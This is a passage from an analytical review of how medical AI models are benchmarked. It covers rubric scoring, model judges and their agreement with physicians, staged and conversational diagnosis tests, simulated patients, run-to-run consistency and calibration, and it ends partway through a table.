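HealthBench tests conversations, but hospitals also want models to summarise records, draft letters and sort referrals. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Stanford, began with a list of 121 such tasks, which clinicians helped to define and check. The tasks are grouped into 22 subcategories and five broad categories: clinical decision support, writing clinical notes, communicating with patients, helping with research, and administration.

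The team then matched the subcategories with 35 benchmarks. It took 17 from earlier work, including PubMedQA and MedHallu, and made 18 new ones. When a task has a fixed answer, a program checks the response. For free text, a panel of language models, which the team calls a jury, rates each response, and the program averages the ratings.

Among nine models from 2024 and early 2025 tested on MedHELM, DeepSeek-R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons and o3-mini won 64%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models did best at writing clinical notes (0.73 to 0.85) and communicating with patients (0.78 to 0.83), worse at clinical decision support (0.56 to 0.72), and worst at administration (0.53 to 0.63). All nine are now out of date. OpenAI says its models ranked at the top of MedHELM by April 2026.

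The jury's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings. This measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. The correlation was 0.43 among the clinicians themselves and 0.36 between ROUGE-L and the clinicians. The jury could therefore replace a clinician about as well as another clinician could, but this is a low standard because the clinicians disagreed so much.

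### Critical items and minor ones

A rubric score can also hide which criteria an answer missed. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) examined this. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and a reference answer for each, then broke the reference answers down into 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Clinicians also graded the models' answers.

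Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted points on average, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The share of criteria they met varied with the weight:

| Weight | Criteria | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 45.5% | 34.1% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 21 | 38.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 41.7% | 32.4% | 32.4% |

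In one case, a patient was admitted with heart failure. A blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models missed this and kept to the admission diagnosis. In another case, a patient with a ruptured aorta needed a transfer to a hospital with vascular surgeons. None of the models clearly stated that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped on the way.

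Ismail and colleagues call the pattern an inversion of clinical priority, but the table supports a weaker claim, that the models reliably handled a few easy items and missed most of the medical content, whatever its weight. The "80% to 90%" for minor items comes from only ten criteria. Above weight 2, the results don't get steadily worse as the weight increases, and Gemini did better on critical items than on those with weight 3 or 4.

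A single case also had a large effect on the scores. The patient was a woman with asthma, a twin pregnancy and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The rubric required the models to weigh the benefits of labetalol, a common blood-pressure drug, against the risk of narrowing her airways, but they ruled the drug out. All three missed 33 of this case's 38 critical criteria. In the other four cases, Claude met between 57% and 64% of the critical criteria, and the other two models each met between 43% and 50%.

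The scores are low partly because Ismail and colleagues kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. Five cases chosen this way can show what kinds of mistakes models make, but not how often they make them in ordinary work.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, shows a similar pattern. It tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as clear communication and standard disclaimers, but 38.8% of those about the medical content of a particular case. The gap appeared in every model. General criteria are not necessarily trivial, so this only partly supports Ismail and colleagues, but it does show how easily polished presentation can raise an average score.

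### Making dangerous errors count

In the HealthBench example above, the answer that recommended ibuprofen scored 28%. An answer that avoided ibuprofen, listed the danger signs and used plain language, but never mentioned emergency care, would score 8/18, or 44%. It would score higher even though it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. Weights reduce this problem, but smaller successes can still make up for a serious failure.

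Benchmark makers have tried several alternatives. Zheng, Li and colleagues give all criteria equal weight but require a minimum number. An answer that meets 9 or fewer of the 30 criteria gets nothing. Above that, the credit is

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21

so 10 criteria earn 5% and 20 earn 52%. On this measure, GPT-5.2 came first with 32.9%, although it met 52.1% of the criteria. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that many answers collect scattered points without covering enough. Most of it follows from the formula, however. A model that met exactly 52.1% of the criteria in every case would get 31.6%. The minimum also doesn't protect against an answer that meets 20 criteria and misses the vital one.

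The minimum of 10 came from answers that physicians wrote for 285 of the cases. On average, those answers met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had considered important. Doctors evidently include much less in an answer than in a rubric, which is another reason to be careful with headlines about models outscoring them.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, apply a stricter rule. They list safety-critical errors for a case, such as misusing a threshold or treating an untested value as a real result, and an answer that makes any of them gets no points for that case. PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic health records, similarly counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint (*InclusionMed*, 2026). With about seven checkpoints per case, a model that had an independent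 90% chance of passing each one would succeed on only about half the cases.

Graders can report a safety flag alongside the total score, which avoids having to decide how much helpfulness makes up for danger. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo suggest such a flag in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), but they have not yet tested whether clinicians would apply it consistently. A flag would suit a hospital better than a single score, because the hospital may want to reject any model that makes a certain error, however good its other answers are.

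### What happens on a patient's laboratory report

The benchmark from Zhao and colleagues also tests whether a model can use medical knowledge without a prompt to do so. Its 1,536 items come in three levels, all in Chinese, and the researchers link each medical criterion to the passage in a guideline or textbook that supports it. If the guideline changes, they can find the criteria that need another look. Ten models took the test in 2026:

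| Level | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standard scenario | A clear question with the facts needed to answer it | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real laboratory report | A full report with little background and no stated problem | 0.182 to 0.447 |

Baichuan-M4, a medically tuned model, scored highest on the standard scenarios, and OpenEvidence scored highest on the laboratory reports. On these reports, models earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant findings but only 16% of the points for recommending what to do next.

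They also earned 17% of the points for matching the findings to evidence. The criteria required the model to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt did not ask for one, so a model could interpret the report correctly and still lose the points. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

### How well model judges agree with doctors

All these large benchmarks use model judges, so their scores are only as accurate as the judges' decisions. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions on HealthBench with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709, where random guessing would give 0.50. That is far from perfect, but GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

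Other medical tests show how much the result depends on the rubric:

| Test | Judge's macro-F1 | Physicians' macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ClinConsensus, with GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ClinConsensus, with a small model trained on physicians' decisions | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The judge did well where the physicians agreed with one another, which suggests that clear criteria matter at least as much as a good judge. But the results for the laboratory reports come from one model's answers, and the judge might do worse on others. GPT-5.1 was also too strict, marking 36.9% of criteria as met when two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An error like this lowers every model's score but may leave the ranking mostly intact. For example, the two ClinConsensus judges agreed on four of the top five models.

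Raw agreement can make a model judge look much better than it is. In one study cited in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, raw agreement was 80%, but kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.59.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger audit, *Reliability without Validity*, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two general chatbot answers, raw agreement with people was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of 0.49.

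This figure has spread into the medical literature, but it applies only to MT-Bench. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third, and none of the three was medical. Chance also can't explain the whole gap. Chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one in three, according to the audit, and at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest is probably because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

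The gap can be much smaller for medical rubrics. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three model judges agreed with the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. The clinicians marked 38% of the criteria as met, and if the judges marked a similar share, kappa would be between 0.85 and 0.89. These figures may overstate the agreement, because a clinician rechecked any decision that at least two of the judges disputed.

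A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In the audit, Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it repeated a comparison, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would be close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues recommend showing each pair in both orders, repeating the test at least three times and checking the judge on at least two benchmarks. Rubric grading avoids position bias between answers because the judge marks one answer at a time.

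### Making the judge's job easier

Yes-or-no criteria leave a judge less room for interpretation than a 1-to-5 rating. In one study that Jiang and colleagues describe, switching from ratings to yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement among 12 model judges by 0.45, though some of that gain may be due to chance because the figure is raw agreement. However, an answer can score well on a list of simple questions by mentioning the right topics, even if what it says about them is wrong. In a test of long expert texts from several fields, models covered over two thirds of the checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

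With a reference answer to compare against, the judge doesn't have to rely on its own medical knowledge. MedThink-Bench provides experts' step-by-step explanations for 500 questions, and its judge's scores correlate strongly with experts' scores. A correlation can be high even if the judge is consistently too generous, so it doesn't replace checking individual decisions.

Using several judges is the least certain remedy. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a test on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A panel is useful when nobody knows which judge is best, but here it was no better than the best single judge. Agreement also varied from 0.34 to 0.97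 between criteria, so judges can apply one criterion badly even when average agreement is acceptable.

### Longer answers and higher scores

To measure the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same questions. Scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the ranking on laboratory reports stayed the same, but on standard scenarios Kimi-K3 overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place.

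This can be consistent with the audit by Norman and colleagues, who found almost no link between an answer's length and the judge's verdict. A judge that doesn't favor long answers can still give them more points, because they have more chances to satisfy the criteria. Some of those points are deserved, since a detailed answer may contain a warning that a short one leaves out.

Whether to subtract points for length depends on the reader. An answer that is twice as long is less useful to a doctor with two minutes between patients, but a rubric that only counts what is present doesn't lower its score for length. OpenAI's penalty on HealthBench Professional is about 2.9 points per 1,000 characters, half the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured, but the two tests are too different for this to show that the penalty is too small.

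### When a company grades its own models

On three medical benchmarks, OpenAI models both judged the answers and scored highest. OpenAI built HealthBench, graded it with GPT-4.1 and reported that its own models came first. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 was the grader and also produced the two highest-scoring sets of answers. An Alibaba team built ClinConsensus, where GPT-5.1 was the main judge and GPT-5.2 came first.

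None of this proves favouritism, but a judge from the same family as the model it grades may make the same mistakes and so give credit for them. High agreement with physicians reduces this worry only if the test covers answers from several companies' models and reports the judge's errors for each separately.

A developer can also gain an advantage by choosing which conversations to include and what the criteria reward, and by training its next model to do well on them. Jiang and colleagues' review of rubrics doesn't settle how large these effects are. OpenAI has less control over HealthBench's criteria because physicians wrote them.

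OpenAI has published the benchmark and its data, so anyone can grade the same answers with another company's model. The company also points to MedHELM and *Medmarks*, where its models have ranked at or near the top, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on a newer independent index, Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, with a score of 58. That index uses a different test and more recent models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's judge was biased. Regrading the HealthBench Professional answers with judges from Anthropic and Google, and having physicians check a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, would test this much more directly.

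## Diagnosis in stages and in conversation

Most rubric tests grade a model's reply to facts that someone else has already collected. In a clinic, collecting the facts is much of the work. A doctor chooses what to ask and which medical tests to order, keeps a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis), and decides when there is enough evidence to stop. The writer of a vignette has already done most of this. Several newer tests give the model facts only when it asks for them.

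### One case, two routes

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, describes a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and drank hand sanitiser. Two AI systems, both using OpenAI's o3 model, started from a short summary and had to request everything else:

| Stage | o3 with a simple prompt | o3 in Microsoft's panel system |
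|---|---|---|
| Early suspicion | Antibiotic toxicity | A toxic substance taken in the hospital |
| Next step | Expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG | A question about hand sanitiser, which the patient admitted drinking |
| Confirmation | None | A toxic alcohol test, which showed raised acetone |
| Diagnosis | Wrong | Correct |
| Cost of the work-up | $3,431 | $795 |

A vignette of this case would probably mention the sanitiser or the acetone, and either detail would give a strong model most of the answer. Microsoft picked the case to show its system at its best, so the case illustrates the skill but not how often models have it.

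### Turning exam questions into conversations

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, which measures how a model's accuracy changes when it has to interview the patient. The test used 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One language model played the patient, answering in everyday language from the vignette. The tested model asked questions until it gave a diagnosis, and a third model graded free-text answers.

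The widely quoted fall from 82% to 62.7% is GPT-4's result with four answer options. The researchers also tested the model on the patient's opening description alone, with no follow-up questions, and on a one-paragraph summary of everything the patient had revealed in the full conversation.

| What the model received | GPT-4, four options | GPT-4, no options | GPT-3.5, four options | GPT-3.5, no options |
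|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% | 65.7% | 37.5% |
| Conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% | 12.3% |
| Summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% | 50.7% | 17.4% |

Two small open-weight models also did worse in conversation. With four answer options, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 42.6% and Llama 2 7B's from 39.5% to 31.9%.

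When GPT-4 read a summary of the patient's answers in a single paragraph, it regained about 4 of the 19 points it had lost, so it had some trouble combining scattered details. It probably lost the other 15 because the facts never came up. Some of those facts may have been hard to elicit, since the prompt listed symptoms, medical history, medications and family history as topics to ask about, and exam vignettes often include examination findings and laboratory results too. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* found a similar fall on neurosurgery board questions, but accuracy improved when the system gave structured access to objective clinical data.

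The answer options also helped a lot. From the opening description alone, GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis more than half the time with four options and 13.3% of the time without them. The free-text scores may be too low, though, because some vignettes fit several diagnoses without the options.

GPT-4 often stopped asking questions too soon. Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations about skin diseases, 45 for each model. GPT-4 had collected a complete history in 71% of its conversations, but when it stopped, an expert could identify a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

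All of these models are several generations old, and there seem to be no published scores for current models on the same cases.

### AgentClinic and a newer test

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) adds medical tests to the conversation. One model plays the doctor, a second plays the patient, a third supplies examination and test results, and a fourth compares the final diagnosis with the answer key. The doctor has 20 exchanges. On cases made from MedQA questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1%, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 3 70B 19%. A model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its score on AgentClinic.

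GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the number of exchanges allowed, from 25% with 10 to 52% with 20 and slightly less with 30. *Medmarks* still included AgentClinic in its May 2026 suite, with the same default of 20 exchanges.

Current models name the right diagnosis far more often, but they can do so without completing the work-up. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) scores 31 models on 333 tasks. To pass a task under its strict rule, a model must make the correct diagnosis, complete all the required clinical actions and ask every question on a must-ask list.

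| Model | Correct diagnosis | Clinical actions | Must-ask questions | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 3.9% |

The best models on this test now lose most on the actions rather than on asking questions. A strict pass rate of 28.8% is hard to judge without knowing how doctors would score under the same rule.

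### Putting a price on every test

A model could do well on AgentClinic by ordering every possible test. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) discourages this by charging for each test. Nori and colleagues built it from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The person or model being tested can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If a requested test isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, which hinted that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate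 and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

A visit costs $300 no matter how many questions the doctor asks, and it ends when the doctor orders tests. Test prices come from a US health system's 2023 price list. A judge model rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the correct one.

Microsoft also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It prompts a single language model to play a panel of five doctors:

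- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding;
- one picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it;
- one objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do;
- one checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

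After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or makes a diagnosis. One version tracks its spending against a budget. Another runs several panels and combines their conclusions.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
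| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel mainly reduced costs. The budget version was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. Without a budget, the panel raised accuracy by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, but using several panels raised it by a statistically significant 7 points. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Most of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians therefore came from o3 itself.

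Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because they were similar on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training ended. The physicians worked only on these 56 cases, while the table's figures for the AI systems cover all 304. This difference doesn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the newer cases.

### What the physicians were missing

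Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticize the comparison because the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues, 21 generalists are too few to represent human diagnostic ability, and the journal chooses its cases because they are atypical. Microsoft concedes much of this. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, explain that the restrictions were meant to allow a fair comparison with "raw human performance". With a search engine, the physicians could also have found the published cases.

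That is a reasonable way to compare what a doctor and a model can do from memory, but a poor guide to what happens to such patients in practice, because a family doctor would refer them to specialists. The benchmark has an answer key only because hospital teams eventually worked out what was wrong. The physicians' 20% and the AI system's 80% therefore don't mean that the system would diagnose four times as many patients as a hospital does.

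The study also could not measure false alarms, because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Giving the physicians more resources wouldn't fix this. A system that always looks for a rare disease might do well on SDBench but put many patients in an ordinary clinic through needless tests.

Microsoft said in June 2025 that neither SDBench nor MAI-DxO was publicly available, which may be why scores for newer models are hard to find. Other researchers have used the panel design for comparison. *GraphDx* (2026), for example, ran it with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 in a different simulated clinic.

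### Twenty-one models and a polygon

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) also released cases in stages, but the models did not have to ask for information. The study gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At each stage, a model answered select-all-that-apply questions and then received the next facts, even if its answers had been wrong. The questions covered differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning.

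The researchers combined the five accuracies into a score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted each accuracy on one of five axes spreading from a central point, joined the points into a polygon and divided its area by that of a perfect polygon. For evenly spaced axes with accuracies a₁ to a₅, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for Grok 4. Rao and colleagues argue that the measure rewards balance and shows differences that are hard to see in plain accuracy, which ranged only from 81% to 90%.

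The formula may explain the wider spread more simply. If a model has the same accuracy in every domain, its score is that accuracy squared, so 81% becomes 66% and 90% becomes 81%. Squaring widens the gap between these two scores without adding information, and the two measures ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

The score also penalizes imbalance very little. A model with 85% accuracy in all five domains scores 72.3%, while one with 50% in a single domain and 93.75% in the other four has the same average and scores 71.5%. An uneven model can score slightly higher than an even one with the same average if its weak domains are next to each other on the chart. A hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

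### How the scoring rule affects the differential

The study's best-known finding is that models name the final diagnosis well but produce poor differentials. Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but less than 40% of the final diagnosis questions, HealthDay (2026) reported. The study counted any answer that was not completely correct as a failure.

Suppose a question about chest pain lists six conditions, four of which belong in the differential. A model that selects only three of the four is right about five of the six options, but it fails. A model that selects all four plus an extra also fails. If a model were right on each option 75% of the time, independently, it would get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶), a failure rate of 82%.

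According to a commentary on the physician's website Peter Attia MD, the models' accuracy on differential diagnoses is about 75% with partial credit. This figure and the all-or-nothing figure can therefore describe the same answers. A final diagnosis usually has a single correct answer, so the all-or-nothing rule lowers a model's score much less there.

Even with partial credit, differentials were the weakest domain. In the study's statistical model, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses. That is a real weakness on this test, but smaller than the headlines implied. The press release, which Technology Networks reprinted as *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, made the gap look larger by contrasting a success rate of "more than 90%" for final diagnoses, which seems to allow partial credit, with the strict failure rate of more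 than 80% for differentials.

Other features of the study may have lowered or raised the scores. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some models' scores. Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) that the cases are public and may have been in the training data, that the models had no access to outside tools, and that medical students graded the answers. No physicians took the test, and there seem to be no PrIME-LLM scores for models released since.

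### Narrowing too early

Rao and colleagues interpret the weak differentials as premature narrowing, in which a model settles on one diagnosis while others are still possible. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails if it lists too many conditions.

*Doctorina MedBench* (March 2026) compared GPT-5, given only a basic prompt, with a dialogue system called AI Doctor on 254 synthetic cases. GPT-5 usually answered right after the patient's opening description, averaging 0.66 exchanges per case, while AI Doctor averaged 11.85.

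| | GPT-5 with a basic prompt | AI Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| Correct differential | 23.6% | 46.7% |
| Correct treatment | 37.6% | 54.5% |

GPT-5 got most diagnoses right even though it asked almost no questions, so the opening descriptions must have contained much of the information it needed. A test that scored only final diagnoses would have shown little difference between the two systems.

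The habit seems to depend partly on the prompt. When Nori and colleagues read through cases on which o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed, o3 alone often stuck to its first impression, while MAI-DxO, using the same model, more often looked for contrary evidence and changed course. A study of real emergency department cases also provides evidence against a general weakness at the start of a case, since o1-preview's advantage over physicians was largest at the earliest stage.

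### Simulated patients and real ones

A language model played the patient in nearly all these conversations, which makes the tests quick and safe to run. Johri and colleagues could process 10,000 conversations in two to three days, and they estimated that people would need about 500 hours just to play the patients. But a simulated patient may be easier to interview than a real one, who can ramble, forget or leave out something embarrassing.

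*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), released in July, tackles this problem in psychiatry, where the way a patient speaks and behaves is part of the evidence. It turns 1,193 anonymised records from six medical centres into simulated patients. Each patient has instructions for presenting its symptoms and a store of memories that it recalls only when the conversation reaches the relevant topic. The model being tested interviews the patient, requests examinations, writes a clinical note, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment.

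Eight experts (five psychiatrists and three psychologists) and 14 trainees did the same tasks. The scores show how closely their work matched the original records:

| | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from the interview | 82.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 51.3% |
| Examinations requested | 91.9% | 71.1% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Content of the clinical note | 88.7% | 82.9% | 45.4% | 50.5% |
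| Diagnostic category | 90.6% | 81.4% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| Specific disorder | 83.2% | 72.6% | 49.9% | 43.2% |

GPT-5.5 trailed the clinicians by about 36 points overall. Baichuan-M2, the best medically tuned model, did slightly worse, trailing by an average of 37.28 points, although the paper's abstract gives that figure as the gap for the strongest model.

Examinations account for much of the gap, but GPT-5.5 still trails by about 28 points without them. Examination requests are scored against what the hospital did, so a sensible request that isn't in the record earns no credit, and clinicians who know hospital routine have an advantage. The interview scores are harder to attribute to the scoring method. GPT-5.5 uncovered 85% of the information about patients' main complaints but only 56% of the information about their mental state, such as signs of hallucinations.

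An automatic rater trained on clinicians' preferences also scored the conversations. It gave the experts 1.22 out of 5 for empathy, lower than any model in the published comparison. A model can score higher on empathy despite conducting a worse interview. In one case, a patient mentioned anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 immediately asked whether the sounds were like whispers in the ear or came from outside, and got 1 for empathy. The small model Qwen3-14B offered comfort and got 4, but it uncovered only 7.5% of the relevant information, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5.

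The 22 clinicians and trainees rated the simulation 3.88 out of 5 overall. When the researchers only gave a model the record and told it to play the patient, 86% of what it said was accurate, but it scored 2.12 for realism, compared with 4.17 for the full version. CRAFT-MD's patients worked much like the simple version, from a vignette and an instruction to use everyday language, so their answers could be accurate without sounding like a real patient's.

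Doctors have also reviewed other teams' simulated patients favorably. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians judged patients built from real family-practice records to be consistent and plausible, even when the patients were meant to be vague or disoriented. Physicians in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) thought vagueness made patients seem authentic, but noticed that some suddenly revealed a symptom late in the conversation or suggested their own diagnosis.

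Plausibility is a weak test, however, because a reply can sound right to a doctor and still be unlike what patients usually say. *The Average Patient* (November 2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients' questionnaire answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The individual answers differed in ways that the distribution of totals did not show. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared dialogue from simulated patients with depression to human dialogue. It found that the method of simulation could matter more than the model's ability, and that smaller models were sometimes closer to real patients than larger ones.

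Direct comparisons are rare because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead used conversations with actors trained to play patients, which its authors acknowledge are an imperfect standard. Trials that compare simulated users with real ones offer another check.

Simulated patients are more useful for comparing models than for predicting accuracy in a clinic. If every model interviews the same patients, an unrealistic patient affects them all, though not necessarily equally. But each model's score may depend on how the patient is simulated. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 as the doctor was 52% accurate when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. Differences that small could be due to chance, but real patients differ from GPT-4 far more than Mixtral does, so accuracy with them could change more.

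## Consistency, confidence and the explanations models give

A patient usually asks a chatbot a question once, but the chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later. An average score doesn't show this inconsistency. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a particular question correctly, its chance of being right in all five of five independent runs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

How much this matters depends on whether the model misses the same questions each time. A model that is always right on the same nine questions out of ten and always wrong on the tenth also averages 90%, but it answers 90% of the questions correctly five times in a row. Real models are somewhere in between. Solar Decide, for example, changed some of its MedQA answers from run to run, although its accuracy barely changed.

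### Ten runs on 45 cases

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* describes a test of 16 ChatGPT models, including o4-mini from April 2025. Each model assessed 45 vignettes ten times, choosing between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care, for a total of 7,200 assessments. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

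The researchers then combined each model's ten answers to a case. Taking the least urgent of the ten raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, or about two cases out of 45. This probably works because ChatGPT models tend to recommend seeing a doctor when people could safely stay at home.

The rule of choosing the least urgent answer would be dangerous for real patients. If a model recognises an emergency in 90% of runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent answers will understate the urgency, and the rule would select that answer. Such errors barely lower the score on a test with few emergencies. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, April 2026) also used 45 cases with the same three levels of urgency, and only two were emergencies.

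Kopka and Feufel ran ten models, up to GPT-5.2, ten times on each of 45 cases. With an ordinary prompt, the models averaged 63.3% correct. A program that always answered "non-emergency" would have scored 66.7%, since that was the right answer for 30 of the cases. On self-care cases, the models were right only 13.4% of the time. A prompt based on how experienced people make quick decisions raised this to 29.8%, but the answers varied between runs about as much as before.

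Some of the models without built-in reasoning rarely or never recommended self-care under the ordinary prompt. On cases where self-care was the right answer, they were very consistent and almost always wrong, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least some of the answers are wrong.

### Calibration and the Brier score

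A model can also give a confidence level with its answer, and researchers can check whether that confidence is well calibrated, as Freyer and colleagues did with the decision models' probabilities. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 of them should be right. If only 140 are right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score penalises each answer according to how far the stated confidence was from the outcome:

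Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the confidence as a probability, and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. For the 200 answers:

- the 140 right answers add 140 × (0.9 − 1)² = 1.4;
- the 60 wrong answers add 60 × (0.9 − 0)² = 48.6;
- the score is (1.4 + 48.6) / 200 = 0.25.

A model that gave every answer a confidence of 50% would also score 0.25, whatever its accuracy. The tested model would have scored 0.21 if it had given all 200 answers a confidence of 70%.

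Many studies instead report the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight. The example has one group, and the error is 0.20.

If a model answered 70% of questions correctly and gave 70% confidence on every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help a reader decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

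### Stated confidence on medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to have the model rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
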